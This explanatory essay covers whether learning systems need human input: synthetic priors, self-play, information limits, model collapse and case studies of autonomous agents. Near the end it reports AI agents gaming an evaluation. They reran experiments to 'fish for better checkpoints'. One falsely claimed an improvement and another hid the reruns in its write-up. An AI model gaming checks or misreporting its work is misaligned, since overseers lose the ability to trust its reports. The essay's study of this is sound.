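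Developers of language models usually collect more human input after pretraining. LeCun and Manyika discuss having people rate the model's outputs and having experts write answers for it to imitate. LeCun expects the expense to become ridiculous as the range of questions grows, because there are always unusual questions that the experts did not cover. He makes an exception for programs and mathematical proofs, which a computer can run or check. These ratings and answers adjust a prior that the model already has, so the need for them doesn't show that pretraining failed to supply one.

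Three projects have tested whether a learned prior needs human data by training networks only on computer-generated data.

### A hundred million invented tables

Much of the world's data is stored in tables. A hospital's table might have one row per patient and one column per measurement, with a last column recording who recovered. For about twenty years, the best way to predict such a column was usually gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

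Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe a network called TabPFN that learned to fill in such columns from invented tables. A program makes each one as follows:

1. It picks the size of the table, the number of columns and the level of difficulty at random.
2. It draws a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point.
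3. It feeds random numbers into the graph and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow transforms them, for instance with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise.
4. It picks some points to serve as columns and one as the target, then distorts the values so that they look more like real data. Some tables also have gaps.

A transformer then learns to predict hidden targets from the rest of the table. Hollmann and colleagues trained it once, on about 100 million tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. To apply it to a real table, a user enters the whole table as a prompt. The parameters stay fixed, so this is in-context learning with rows as the examples.

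The tests of TabPFN covered 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the classification problems, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. With default settings, it scored 0.939 against 0.752 for CatBoost, the best of the gradient-boosting programs, on a scale where 1 is the best result on each dataset and 0 the worst. CatBoost still won on some datasets.

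A prior that contains no real tables can work well on real tables. But people designed the program that generates the artificial tables, and they built many assumptions into it, including that columns are related by cause and effect. They also designed the network for tables, so that its predictions do not depend on the order of the rows or columns. Hollmann and colleagues describe the change as a shift from writing an algorithm's instructions to defining examples of what it should do. For example, instead of writing a procedure for handling missing values, they included tables with gaps and let the network learn one.

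The human assumptions have moved from the learning algorithm into the prior, where they still set limits. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a newer set of such models and notes that they work on a real table to the extent that it resembles the invented ones. Researchers have therefore kept revising the invented tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) lists several versions, including one that mixes in more decision trees and one whose causal relationships drift over time. Real data can also help. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) trained TabPFN further on real tables, which improved its performance across 29 small datasets.

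It is hard to say how much of the success comes from the invented tables. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that the second version of TabPFN got a richer prior and a new architecture at the same time, so nobody can credit its gains to the prior alone. The lead over older methods also depends on the field. *TabPFN-3*, a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, says that models of this type have replaced gradient boosting as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. But a study of medical records found that older methods performed as well as these models (*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*).

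None of this supports the claim that people must supply an assumption for each new problem. The hospital and a factory can use the same network, and each has to give it only the data in its table. People keep revising the prior to improve predictions, but an existing network would still work as well as it does now if they stopped.

### Random programs

Causal graphs with decision trees reflect a fairly specific assumption about what data look like. Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced them with the random programs of Solomonoff induction, which are close to the broadest prior available. They ran the programs for a limited time and trained networks to predict the output.

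Grau-Moya and colleagues used programs in a language with seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, jump, and print. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed a sequence of up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The networks trained on 64 million of these sequences. In theory, a network with enough capacity and perfect training would converge on a time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture, though the researchers call those conditions unrealistic.

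Larger networks predicted the programs' output better than smaller ones. Some of what the networks learned also helped them on problems they had not trained on. Transformers became slightly more accurate on a set of fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. LSTMs, an older type of network, gained most on sequences in which each symbol depends on the last few.

These gains are modest, probably in part because the prior is so broad. A random program could in principle draw a cow or print the works of Shakespeare, but this is too unlikely for anyone ever to see it happen. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore proved that changing how often each program is sampled preserves universality, roughly as long as every program keeps some chance of being sampled. Their adjusted sampler produced interesting programs 137 times as often as plain random sampling. They hope to shift the sampling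 further towards human tasks, which would bring back human assumptions.

A learner could instead work out for itself which programs to favour. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal version, which starts with a prior over all the ways of weighting programs, much like Baxter's family of hypothesis classes. Like Solomonoff induction, it is impossible to run.

### Programs that a second network writes

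In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found a practical way to let the choice of programs adapt. They start with two randomly initialized transformers, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs, a simple universal computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict the output one byte at a time. The generator earns a reward for programs that are useful to the learner, and the cycle repeats.

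The reward is the delicate part. Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are as hard as anything and there is nothing in them to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program with output $y$ by

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \right\rangle\right|.$$

Here $\nabla L(y)$ is the gradient, which shows how changes in the learner's parameters would affect its loss on $y$. The difference $\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{now}}$ measures how far those parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far, and $P$ rescales each parameter. The reward is low for programs the learner has already mastered, because the gradient is close to zero. It is also low for programs whose output is noise, because the gradient points in a direction unrelated to the learner's recent progress.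 The reward is high for programs that build on what the learner has recently learned.

Cowsik and colleagues then measured how well the learner predicted real data that neither network had trained on. The losses below are for versions with a million parameters, in bits per byte. A learner that gives every byte the same probability has a loss of 8.

| Data | Trained on random programs | Trained on the generator's programs |
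|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Source code in C | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 7.39 | 3.38 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Both columns use programs from the same universal language, so the difference comes from which programs the learner saw. The generator had produced Fibonacci sequences by round 512, while a sample of 164 million random programs contained none. The last row is a check, since random bytes should be unpredictable.

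A loss of 5.34 bits on web text is still high. The learner has removed only about a third of the uncertainty, and it does not know English. As computing power $C$ increased, its loss followed the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b},$$

with $b$ about 0.123 for text. Halving the part of the loss above the floor $E$ therefore takes about 280 times as much computing. The exponents that other researchers have reported for training on text directly are somewhat lower, between 0.048 and 0.099. That comparison flatters self-play, because a network that has never seen any text can be expected to have a higher floor.

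Cowsik and colleagues explain the floor by distinguishing two things a network learns from ordinary data. It learns general structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, which occurs in many kinds of sequence. It also learns contingent information, such as which animal the letters c, a, t stand for. Self-play can teach the general structure but not the contingent information, and they accept that facts about a particular world must come from contact with that world. That contact doesn't always have to involve people, although learning what English words mean more or less does.

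The learner also showed in-context learning. Given enough examples in its input, it reversed strings almost perfectly and looked up entries in a small dictionary it had just read. When adding two numbers, it first copied earlier bytes, then, after several confident mistakes, spread its probability over many possible answers. After about four examples, it got the lower four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight, the upper four as well. Learners trained on random programs showed little in-context learning.

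In one comparison, a human assumption still helped where it fitted the data. Cowsik and colleagues also trained a network on sentences from random grammars, which people devised to imitate the nested structure of language. The network beat self-play on text and code but lost to it on images, music and speech.

"Zero data" also needs some qualification. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several others. They gave the programming language ten shortcuts modelled on patterns that human programmers use. They also adjusted settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on real web text and DNA, so the settings reflected a little information about real data, although neither network trained on any. The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and nobody yet knows whether the trend continues in larger ones.

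A more practical use might be to give ordinary training a head start. A model that started from the self-play network needed 320 million tokens of recorded sound to finish training, compared with 496 million from a random start. Most of its lead in accuracy had disappeared by the end, and the comparison doesn't include the computation used for self-play.

### The network's own share

Ebtekar and colleagues caution that synthetic data from random programs cannot fully explain any success a network has in predicting new sequences. As in the nineteen-number problem, a network that fits the training data could still do anything elsewhere. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on 64 million sequences, but there are about $10^{315}$ possible sequences of 256 symbols from their alphabet. Success on new sequences must therefore come partly from a bias the network had before training, such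 as the preference for simple functions described earlier.

Grau-Moya and colleagues' own results support this. They trained several types of network on sequences of 256 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 1,024. When each symbol depended on the last few, the LSTMs still predicted well and the transformers failed, although the large transformer had matched the best possible predictor at the original length. The networks were all trained on the same data, so the data could not have caused this difference.

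People chose those architectures, so all three projects still include a human contribution, even where they no longer use human data. People design the network once, and they don't always know in advance what effect the design will have. One of the types that Grau-Moya and colleagues tried, the Tape-RNN, has an extra memory that was supposed to help it predict, but it was among the worst predictors on the same kind of sequence.

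## Can a system gain knowledge from data it makes itself?

In the experiment by Cowsik and colleagues, a network that had never trained on real text got better at predicting it by training on programs that a second network wrote. This is puzzling because theorems in information theory imply that processing data never adds information about the world. Some people conclude that a system that trains on its own output must stop improving until it receives new data. This would limit reach, and the argument does not depend on any particular weighting of the possible target functions.

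### Processing cannot add information

Suppose a fair coin lies under a glass, and a blurry camera correctly reports which side is up 90% of the time. The mutual information between the report and the coin, which is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other, is about 0.53 out of a possible 1. A program could sharpen the picture, describe it in words or make a thousand altered copies, but it has only the picture to work from, so its output can't carry more than those 0.53 bits about the coin.

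In general, let $W$ be the state of the world, $X$ the data, and $Y$ anything that a process makes from $X$ alone, with or without random choices. The data-processing inequality is

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

Someone who has $X$ learns nothing more about $W$ from $Y$, because they could have made $Y$ themselves. So $X$ and $Y$ together carry as much information about $W$ as $X$ alone. They also carry at least as much as $Y$ alone, so $Y$ can't carry more than $X$.

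This inequality concerns averages over a known probability distribution. The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues that no short program can reliably create information from nothing is a version that holds for any particular sequence of unseen data $x$. Suppose a program $r$ consults the oracle $q$, tosses as many coins as it likes, and produces some text $p$, such as the code of a new predictor. If $MI^q(p:x)$ is again the number of bits that reading $p$ would save a Solomonoff learner, then

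$$\mathbb{E}\left[MI^q(p:x)\right] \le |r| + c,$$

where $|r|$ is the program's length in bits and $c$ is a constant.

This is because a Solomonoff learner's mixture already includes a program that runs $r$, obtains a $p$ and predicts with it. That program's weight is about $2^{-|r|}$, so a learner given $p$ can gain only about $|r|$ bits on average. The proof also implies that the chance of beating this bound by 20 bits through luck is less than one in a million. A long program can provide more information about $x$, but only what its code already contains.

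The same bound applies to engineers if human thinking is computable. People have still learned a great deal over the centuries, partly because they keep receiving new information. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a learner in 1960 could not on its own have worked out, for example, later trends in art and politics or the readings of new instruments such as modern telescopes.

### Learning chess from the rules

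DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* where the information in its network came from. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, but the trained network takes up megabytes. According to both theorems, the network contains hardly any information beyond the rules and the algorithm.

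In a smaller game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rules imply, without stating it, that a player should leave a multiple of four whenever possible. If a player leaves four counters, the opponent has to leave one, two or three, and the player takes them all. A player who leaves eight can leave four on the next turn, a player who leaves twelve can leave eight, and so on. A program can discover this strategy by playing against itself, but everything it learns already follows from the rules.

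The rules of chess determine the best move in every position. A short program could in principle find it by working backwards from every possible ending, but there are far too many positions for any computer to do this. AlphaZero's training produces a usable approximation of these best moves. A player with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the trained network, but everyone else could learn a lot.

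Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, put numbers on this difference. A list has $n$ entries, all of them 0 except for a single 1 in an unknown place. The complete list reveals the place exactly, which is worth $\log_2 n$ bits. A reader who has checked only the first $b$ entries has on average

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

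bits. With 1,024 entries, the list contains 10 bits about the place, and a reader who has checked half of it has 5.5. Reading on brings the rest within reach, although the list never changes.

The data-processing inequality therefore limits what a system can work out from its data, but the system may be far below that limit. The same can be true of a language model trained on text. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, showed that a language model with a fixed amount of human text could write more text and use it to improve its own pretraining, without learning from a stronger model. In another project, Yang expanded small, specialised document collections into larger and more varied synthetic ones, from which a model absorbed the facts more easily. Neither result conflicts with the inequality, because a model can find new uses for what its documents already contain.

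The ceiling matters for facts that cannot be worked out from the data. For example, AlphaZero could not learn who the world chess champion is by playing against itself, however many games it played.

### A measure for limited observers

Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure of information that takes limited computing power into account. Let $X$ be a dataset, and consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to it within a time limit $T$. Choose the one that minimises the total

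$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call these terms the *epiplexity* and the time-bounded entropy of the data. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with this time limit can extract, and the entropy measures what still looks random to it.

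A long run of alternating 0s and 1s has low entropy and low epiplexity, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program for predicting them is also short and gives each outcome a probability of one half.

On this measure, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, though nobody had proved it when Finzi and colleagues wrote their paper. If they do, stretching $k$ random bits into $n$ raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly $n-k$ bits. An observer with unlimited time would find no increase, because it could try every seed. But the new information is only unpredictability, so a system can learn almost nothing from it.

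Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to look for new structure. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells that were either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule set each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. They started from random rows, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

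| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computing to run, but only rule 54 gave the model much to learn. Rule 54's patterns are too complicated to calculate quickly but regular enough to predict in part. Finzi and colleagues recommend avoiding processes that are easy to run backwards, such as rule 15, when making synthetic data.

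Even rearranging data can help a model learn. In another experiment, models trained on records of chess games learned more structure when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them. Working out which moves could have led to a position is harder than following the moves to the end, and the models seem to have learned more about chess by doing it.

The evidence for new structure is weaker than the evidence for new randomness. Finzi and colleagues proved, under a similar cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They admit this is very modest, so the case for anything larger rests on estimates from neural networks. Epiplexity also measures how much structure a learner extracts, whether or not it is useful, so a system could learn a great deal about rule 54 without getting better at medicine.

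### Copies of copies

A system that computes consequences from its data can improve, but there is no similar reason to expect improvement from one that only imitates its own output. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorate when each generation trains on text from the one before, and that rare kinds of content disappear first. Researchers call this model collapse. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that they could prevent it by adding the synthetic data to the original real data instead of replacing the real data.

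Zenil and colleagues explain both results with simple mathematics. Suppose a model produces text with probabilities $Q$, and its successor $R$ trains on that text. The successor's expected log loss is

$$H(Q) + D(Q \,\|\, R),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the unpredictability of the text and $D(Q \,\|\, R)$ is a measure of how far $R$ differs from $Q$. The first term is the same for every successor, and the second is zero only if $R$ equals $Q$. Under this objective, then, the best possible successor is an exact copy, which is no better than the original.

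In practice the successor trains on a limited sample, and the copy gets worse. For example, suppose a model writes children's stories, each about one of ten animals, all equally likely. The chance that two of its stories are about different animals is 90%. If each generation trains on $N$ stories from the last and reproduces their frequencies, this chance falls on average by a factor of $1 - 1/N$ per generation. With 100 stories per generation, it falls to about 33% after 100 generations, and eventually every story is about the same animal. Rare subjects are especially likely to disappear. A subject that appears in 1% of stories has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once it is absent, no later generation can recover it.

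Mixing real data into the updates can remove the model's original error. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of real data in update $t$, counting from zero. If we ignore sampling errors, each update multiplies what remains of the original error by $1-\alpha_t$. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 updates, although the last update used just 1% real data. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which shrink too quickly, half the error remains permanently. The error disappears if the shares add up to infinity, even if they shrink towards zero. With limited samples, it still disappears if the amount of real data in each update also grows without limit.

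Zenil and colleagues correct two stronger claims in the current version of their paper. One was that the share of outside data in each generation must stay above some fixed level. The shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are a counterexample. The other was that a preference for short programs, as in Solomonoff induction, lets a learner escape the data-processing inequality. Such a preference can help a learner find a pattern sooner, but it doesn't raise the limit set by the inequality.

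The earlier version had already had some influence. An essay on Web Directions, a site for designers and engineers, quotes a blog post's claim that the paper "formally proves that recursive self-improvement in LLMs is mathematically impossible". The calculations show only that imitation alone does not produce improvement. Zenil and colleagues still hold that self-improvement requires what they call symbolic model synthesis, in which the system builds and tests explicit models such as programs, equations or causal theories. But they accept any neural network that does this, so the requirement excludes much less than its name suggests.

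### Outside information and human input

Collapse happens when nothing independent of the model can show that it is wrong. People could provide that check, but so could many other sources. Zenil and colleagues write that "External information is not synonymous with human text", and list a sensor reading, a failed experiment and a proof checker among the alternatives. In their view, the danger is that the system stops getting information from the world, which need not happen when people are no longer involved. They also point out that a large collection of real text may correct very little if the model has already learned what it contains.

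Of the alternatives, a sensor or an experiment supplies information that was not in the system's data, so it raises the limit on what the system can learn. A proof checker usually does not, because its verdicts follow from axioms and rules that the system may already have, but it can still change what the system trains on. Suppose a model solves one puzzle in ten. It writes 1,000 answers, a program checks them, and the successor trains only on the 100 or so correct ones. A successor that imitated this selection perfectly would always be right, so imitation now improves on the original model.

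Similarly, a chess program that learns through self-play produces nearly all its own games, but the rules, which it can't change, determine who wins.

Selecting synthetic data can add human input that is easy to overlook. Zenil and colleagues stress that anyone who filters or reweights the data changes the target that the next model imitates. If an engineer picks out the good answers from the 1,000, the improvement depends on her judgement, even though a machine wrote every word. If a program picks them, the last human input may have been writing that program.

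Zenil and colleagues see a harder problem in open-ended research. Chess is scored the same way however strong the player becomes, but a system that studies an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which apparent patterns are faults in the equipment. It has to improve its tests along with its theories, and it could end up with tests that only confirm its existing theories. Scientists face the same danger and use failed replications and conflicting observations to guard against it. Zenil and colleagues say a machine would need something with the same function, though it need not copy human institutions.

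### When a learner changes its own hypothesis class

A system with plenty of outside data could still ruin its ability to learn by modifying itself badly. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove exactly when such changes threaten a standard guarantee. The guarantee is that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to get that close to the best available rule, wherever the examples come from.

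The theorem is that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of everything the system could reach stays below some fixed number. The VC dimension of a hypothesis class is a measure of its capacity, defined as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. The theorem assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging source, that training and validation examples are separate, and that the loss from any mistake has a fixed maximum. It also assumes that the system changes one part of itself at a time, and it ignores computing time.

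In their example, a learner sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. The class of polynomials up to degree $d$ has a VC dimension of $d+1$. With 100 different points, a polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit no longer shows that the learner has found a pattern, though each increase in degree may have looked like progress.

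Limiting the size of each class separately isn't enough. A system that considers one rule at a time has only one rule in each class, but if it uses the data to decide which rule to consider next, and could end up at any rule, it is in effect choosing from all of them.

Wang and colleagues propose that the system accept a change only if it passes two tests:

- The new hypothesis class must lie within a larger family of rules that somebody or something fixed before looking at the validation data, and that family must have a limited VC dimension.
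- The error on the validation data must fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the most by which measured and true error are likely to differ for any rule in the family, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having.

The measured old and new errors can each be off by up to $\varepsilon$, so a change that passes the second test has very probably lowered the true error by at least $\tau$. A system that starts with an error of 30% can accept at most 25 changes if the best rule in the family has an error of 5% and $\tau$ is one percentage point.

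The permitted capacity can grow as more examples arrive, with a new guarantee for each amount of data, so the fact that improvements run out at any fixed capacity does not necessarily limit what the system can learn. The proof does not require the examples to come from people. Even a method with unlimited capacity can learn. Nearest neighbours, for example, does so from every fixed source, though no single number of examples is enough for all sources.

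The two tests protect the system only while they remain in force. A system that can edit them may score better by weakening them, so the tests need protection, and whatever protects them needs protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every new version of them to preserve the limit on capacity. They do not claim to have solved the problem. Making the tests unchangeable requires human input only at the design stage.

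### Can a program approve its own upgrades?

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study the judge that decides whether an upgrade is an improvement. Their judge, or gate, is a program that receives the current version of a system and a proposed new one, and must always stop with an answer. Ideally it would never accept a change that is not an improvement and never reject one that is. They prove, with a computer-checked version of the proof, that no gate can do both for all possible programs:

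1. Give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain test, and 0 otherwise. Let the current version output 0.
2. Write a new version that first runs the gate on itself. If the gate would accept it, it outputs 0. If the gate would reject it, it outputs 1.
3. If the gate accepts the new version, it has accepted something that is no better. If it rejects the new version, it has rejected an improvement.

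This resembles Putnam's construction, with a judge in place of a predictor. A gate that makes random choices also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Requiring the gate to pick only one good upgrade from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because the program that writes the list can be built to defeat the gate in the same way.

A gate can easily meet either requirement alone, by rejecting everything to avoid bad changes or accepting everything to avoid missing good ones. A gate that requires a mathematical proof of improvement is more useful. It never wrongly approves a change if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. Moser and colleagues say explicitly that their theorems do not show that self-improvement is impossible.

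The difficulty disappears if the gate tests a limited number of programs and scores each one only on what it does within a time limit. The gate can then run every program and compare the scores. The trick fails because a program would have to run the whole gate before answering, which takes longer than the time limit.

But a time limit allows another kind of failure. Suppose a system can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to finish any of them in time. Its timed score is 0, and its true score is 10. An upgrade makes it solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another, so the timed score rises to 1 while the true score falls to 9. After five such upgrades, both scores are 5. The gate approves every upgrade, even though no deception is involved. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. This would reveal the loss, and a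 program could do it.

They also observe that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program that always stops with an answer. This exemption comes from their definition of a gate and does not show that a person would judge every upgrade correctly. If human judgement is computable, a candidate that could simulate the person might defeat her in the same way. The theorems also do not cover a gate that waits for the result of a physical experiment, whether or not a person is involved.

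## What human input have the most autonomous systems used?

We have to examine particular systems to find out how much human help they have needed, because theorems about self-improvement do not show this. For each system, we can ask which of the five kinds of human input people gave it: design, data, objective, checking of results, and correction while the system runs.

### Games with a built-in referee

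DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, its self-taught chess program, in 2017. The program also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network takes a position, gives every move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program explores the most promising moves several turns ahead, using the rules to work out each new position, and then chooses one.
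3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. The network's parameters change so that it better predicts the moves the search favoured and the results of the games.

AlphaZero's network started with random parameters. In chess, it took about four hours on thousands of specialised processors to overtake Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Once fully trained, it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. Critics thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match, published the next year, by 155 wins to 6.

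Before AlphaZero played its first game, people designed its network and search, wrote the rules into the program and decided how to represent a board as numbers. It then trained by playing 44 million games of chess against itself, far more than people could have scored, and a program containing the rules scored every one. It could learn another game by the same method, given that game's rules. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of working them out from the rules, though it still needed the result of each game from something that could apply the rules.

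### Problems that a model sets itself

Few subjects have a way of checking results as good as the rules of chess. Absolute Zero, a 2025 self-play method for training language models, uses a programming language to check results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this kind of self-play as the closest that existing training methods come to an autonomous curriculum.

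One model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a code interpreter runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits some examples. The interpreter checks each answer. If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts at a task, the proposer's reward for that task is

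$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } s > 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0. \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver manages one time in eight, and nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. It therefore does best by writing problems that are hard but possible. A version built on a coding model with 7 billion parameters gained about ten points on average across tests of coding and mathematics. The only example people gave it was a program that returns its input unchanged.

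The "zero" refers only to new tasks, because the base model had already trained on a huge amount of human text and code. The self-play experiment by Cowsik and colleagues also removed the pretrained model, but its networks were tiny and much less capable. Chen and colleagues also report that this kind of self-play tends to collapse unless something controls which data enter training and ties the reward to reality. Proposers can settle on a narrow range of problems that earn the reward but teach the solver little. So far, people have designed the safeguards against this.

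A-Evolve-Training, a 2026 system described by Chen and colleagues, took over more of the engineer's work. It ran all the post-training (the training after pretraining) of a 30-billion-parameter model. Over four rounds and several weeks, with no human in the loop, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. Its entry scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth of about 4,000.

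Partway through, the system's own development score reached record highs while its external score stayed the same. It detected this and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. Engineers usually make this kind of correction, but the system could make it only because it had an independent score for comparison. People had also set its objective and the range of changes it could try.

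### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had each offered a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's proof shows that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make the fluid's speed grow without limit within a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased model, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and sent 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math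 solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The same account shows how much the staff did while the agents were working:

- They gave different groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that the fluid always stays smooth and others for a disproof.
- They set some easier problems too. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without any outside force.
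- They took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
- They used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The group that found the proof received help of this kind.
- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

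Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but also as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit, because no human had to supply the central idea or check the proof's steps, but people did manage the search. Nobody has published a comparison with an unmanaged run, so it is hard to say how much the management mattered. Some of that management looks easy to automate. A program could follow a rule such as moving more agents to the harder version of a problem once a simpler version is solved, and Codex already combined the groups' ideas.

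There is also a dispute about whether unpublished human work contributed. The mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to attack such equations through the outside force. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, took up their approach about a year before the announcement, with help from Anthropic's models. On August 15 they used the approach to prove that the Euler equations can blow up. OpenAI began its effort on September 1, after its researchers heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. They later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

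According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of this work before its release, and points out that the two Euler results differ because Buckmaster and Alpöge's version includes an outside force. But it says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

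The rumour counts as human input even if no data leaked, because it influenced which problems people chose and when they started. If some of the unpublished work reached the model, the proof also drew on new human data and would be weaker evidence of what agents can discover by themselves. Either way, the model had learned from centuries of published mathematics, and its agents could consult a stored copy of the internet.

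### Research without a referee

A proof checker can verify a proof, but no program can reliably judge whether AI research is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform without such a program. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that new data have drifted from the old when using a neural network for tabular data, such as TabPFN.

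Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The original papers' authors then graded the two resulting papers as if they were submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were close to those the human authors started with, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

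People intervened three times during the runs, to fix a bug in the software that connected the agent to the model, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable version of the papers. None of these interventions supplied a research idea. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

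*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI that did give agents a score to aim for. The agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

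GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up did not mention them. People had to go through the results to find this out.

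Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not fully match the human method, even though their training data probably included it. So the difficulty was in making the method work as well as in thinking of it.

The table sets these cases side by side. The language models in the last five rows all began with pretraining on human data.

| System | Design by people | Data from people | Objective | Who or what checked the results | Human correction during the run |
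|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Network, search, rules of the game | None | Winning, as the rules define it | A program that knew the rules | None reported |
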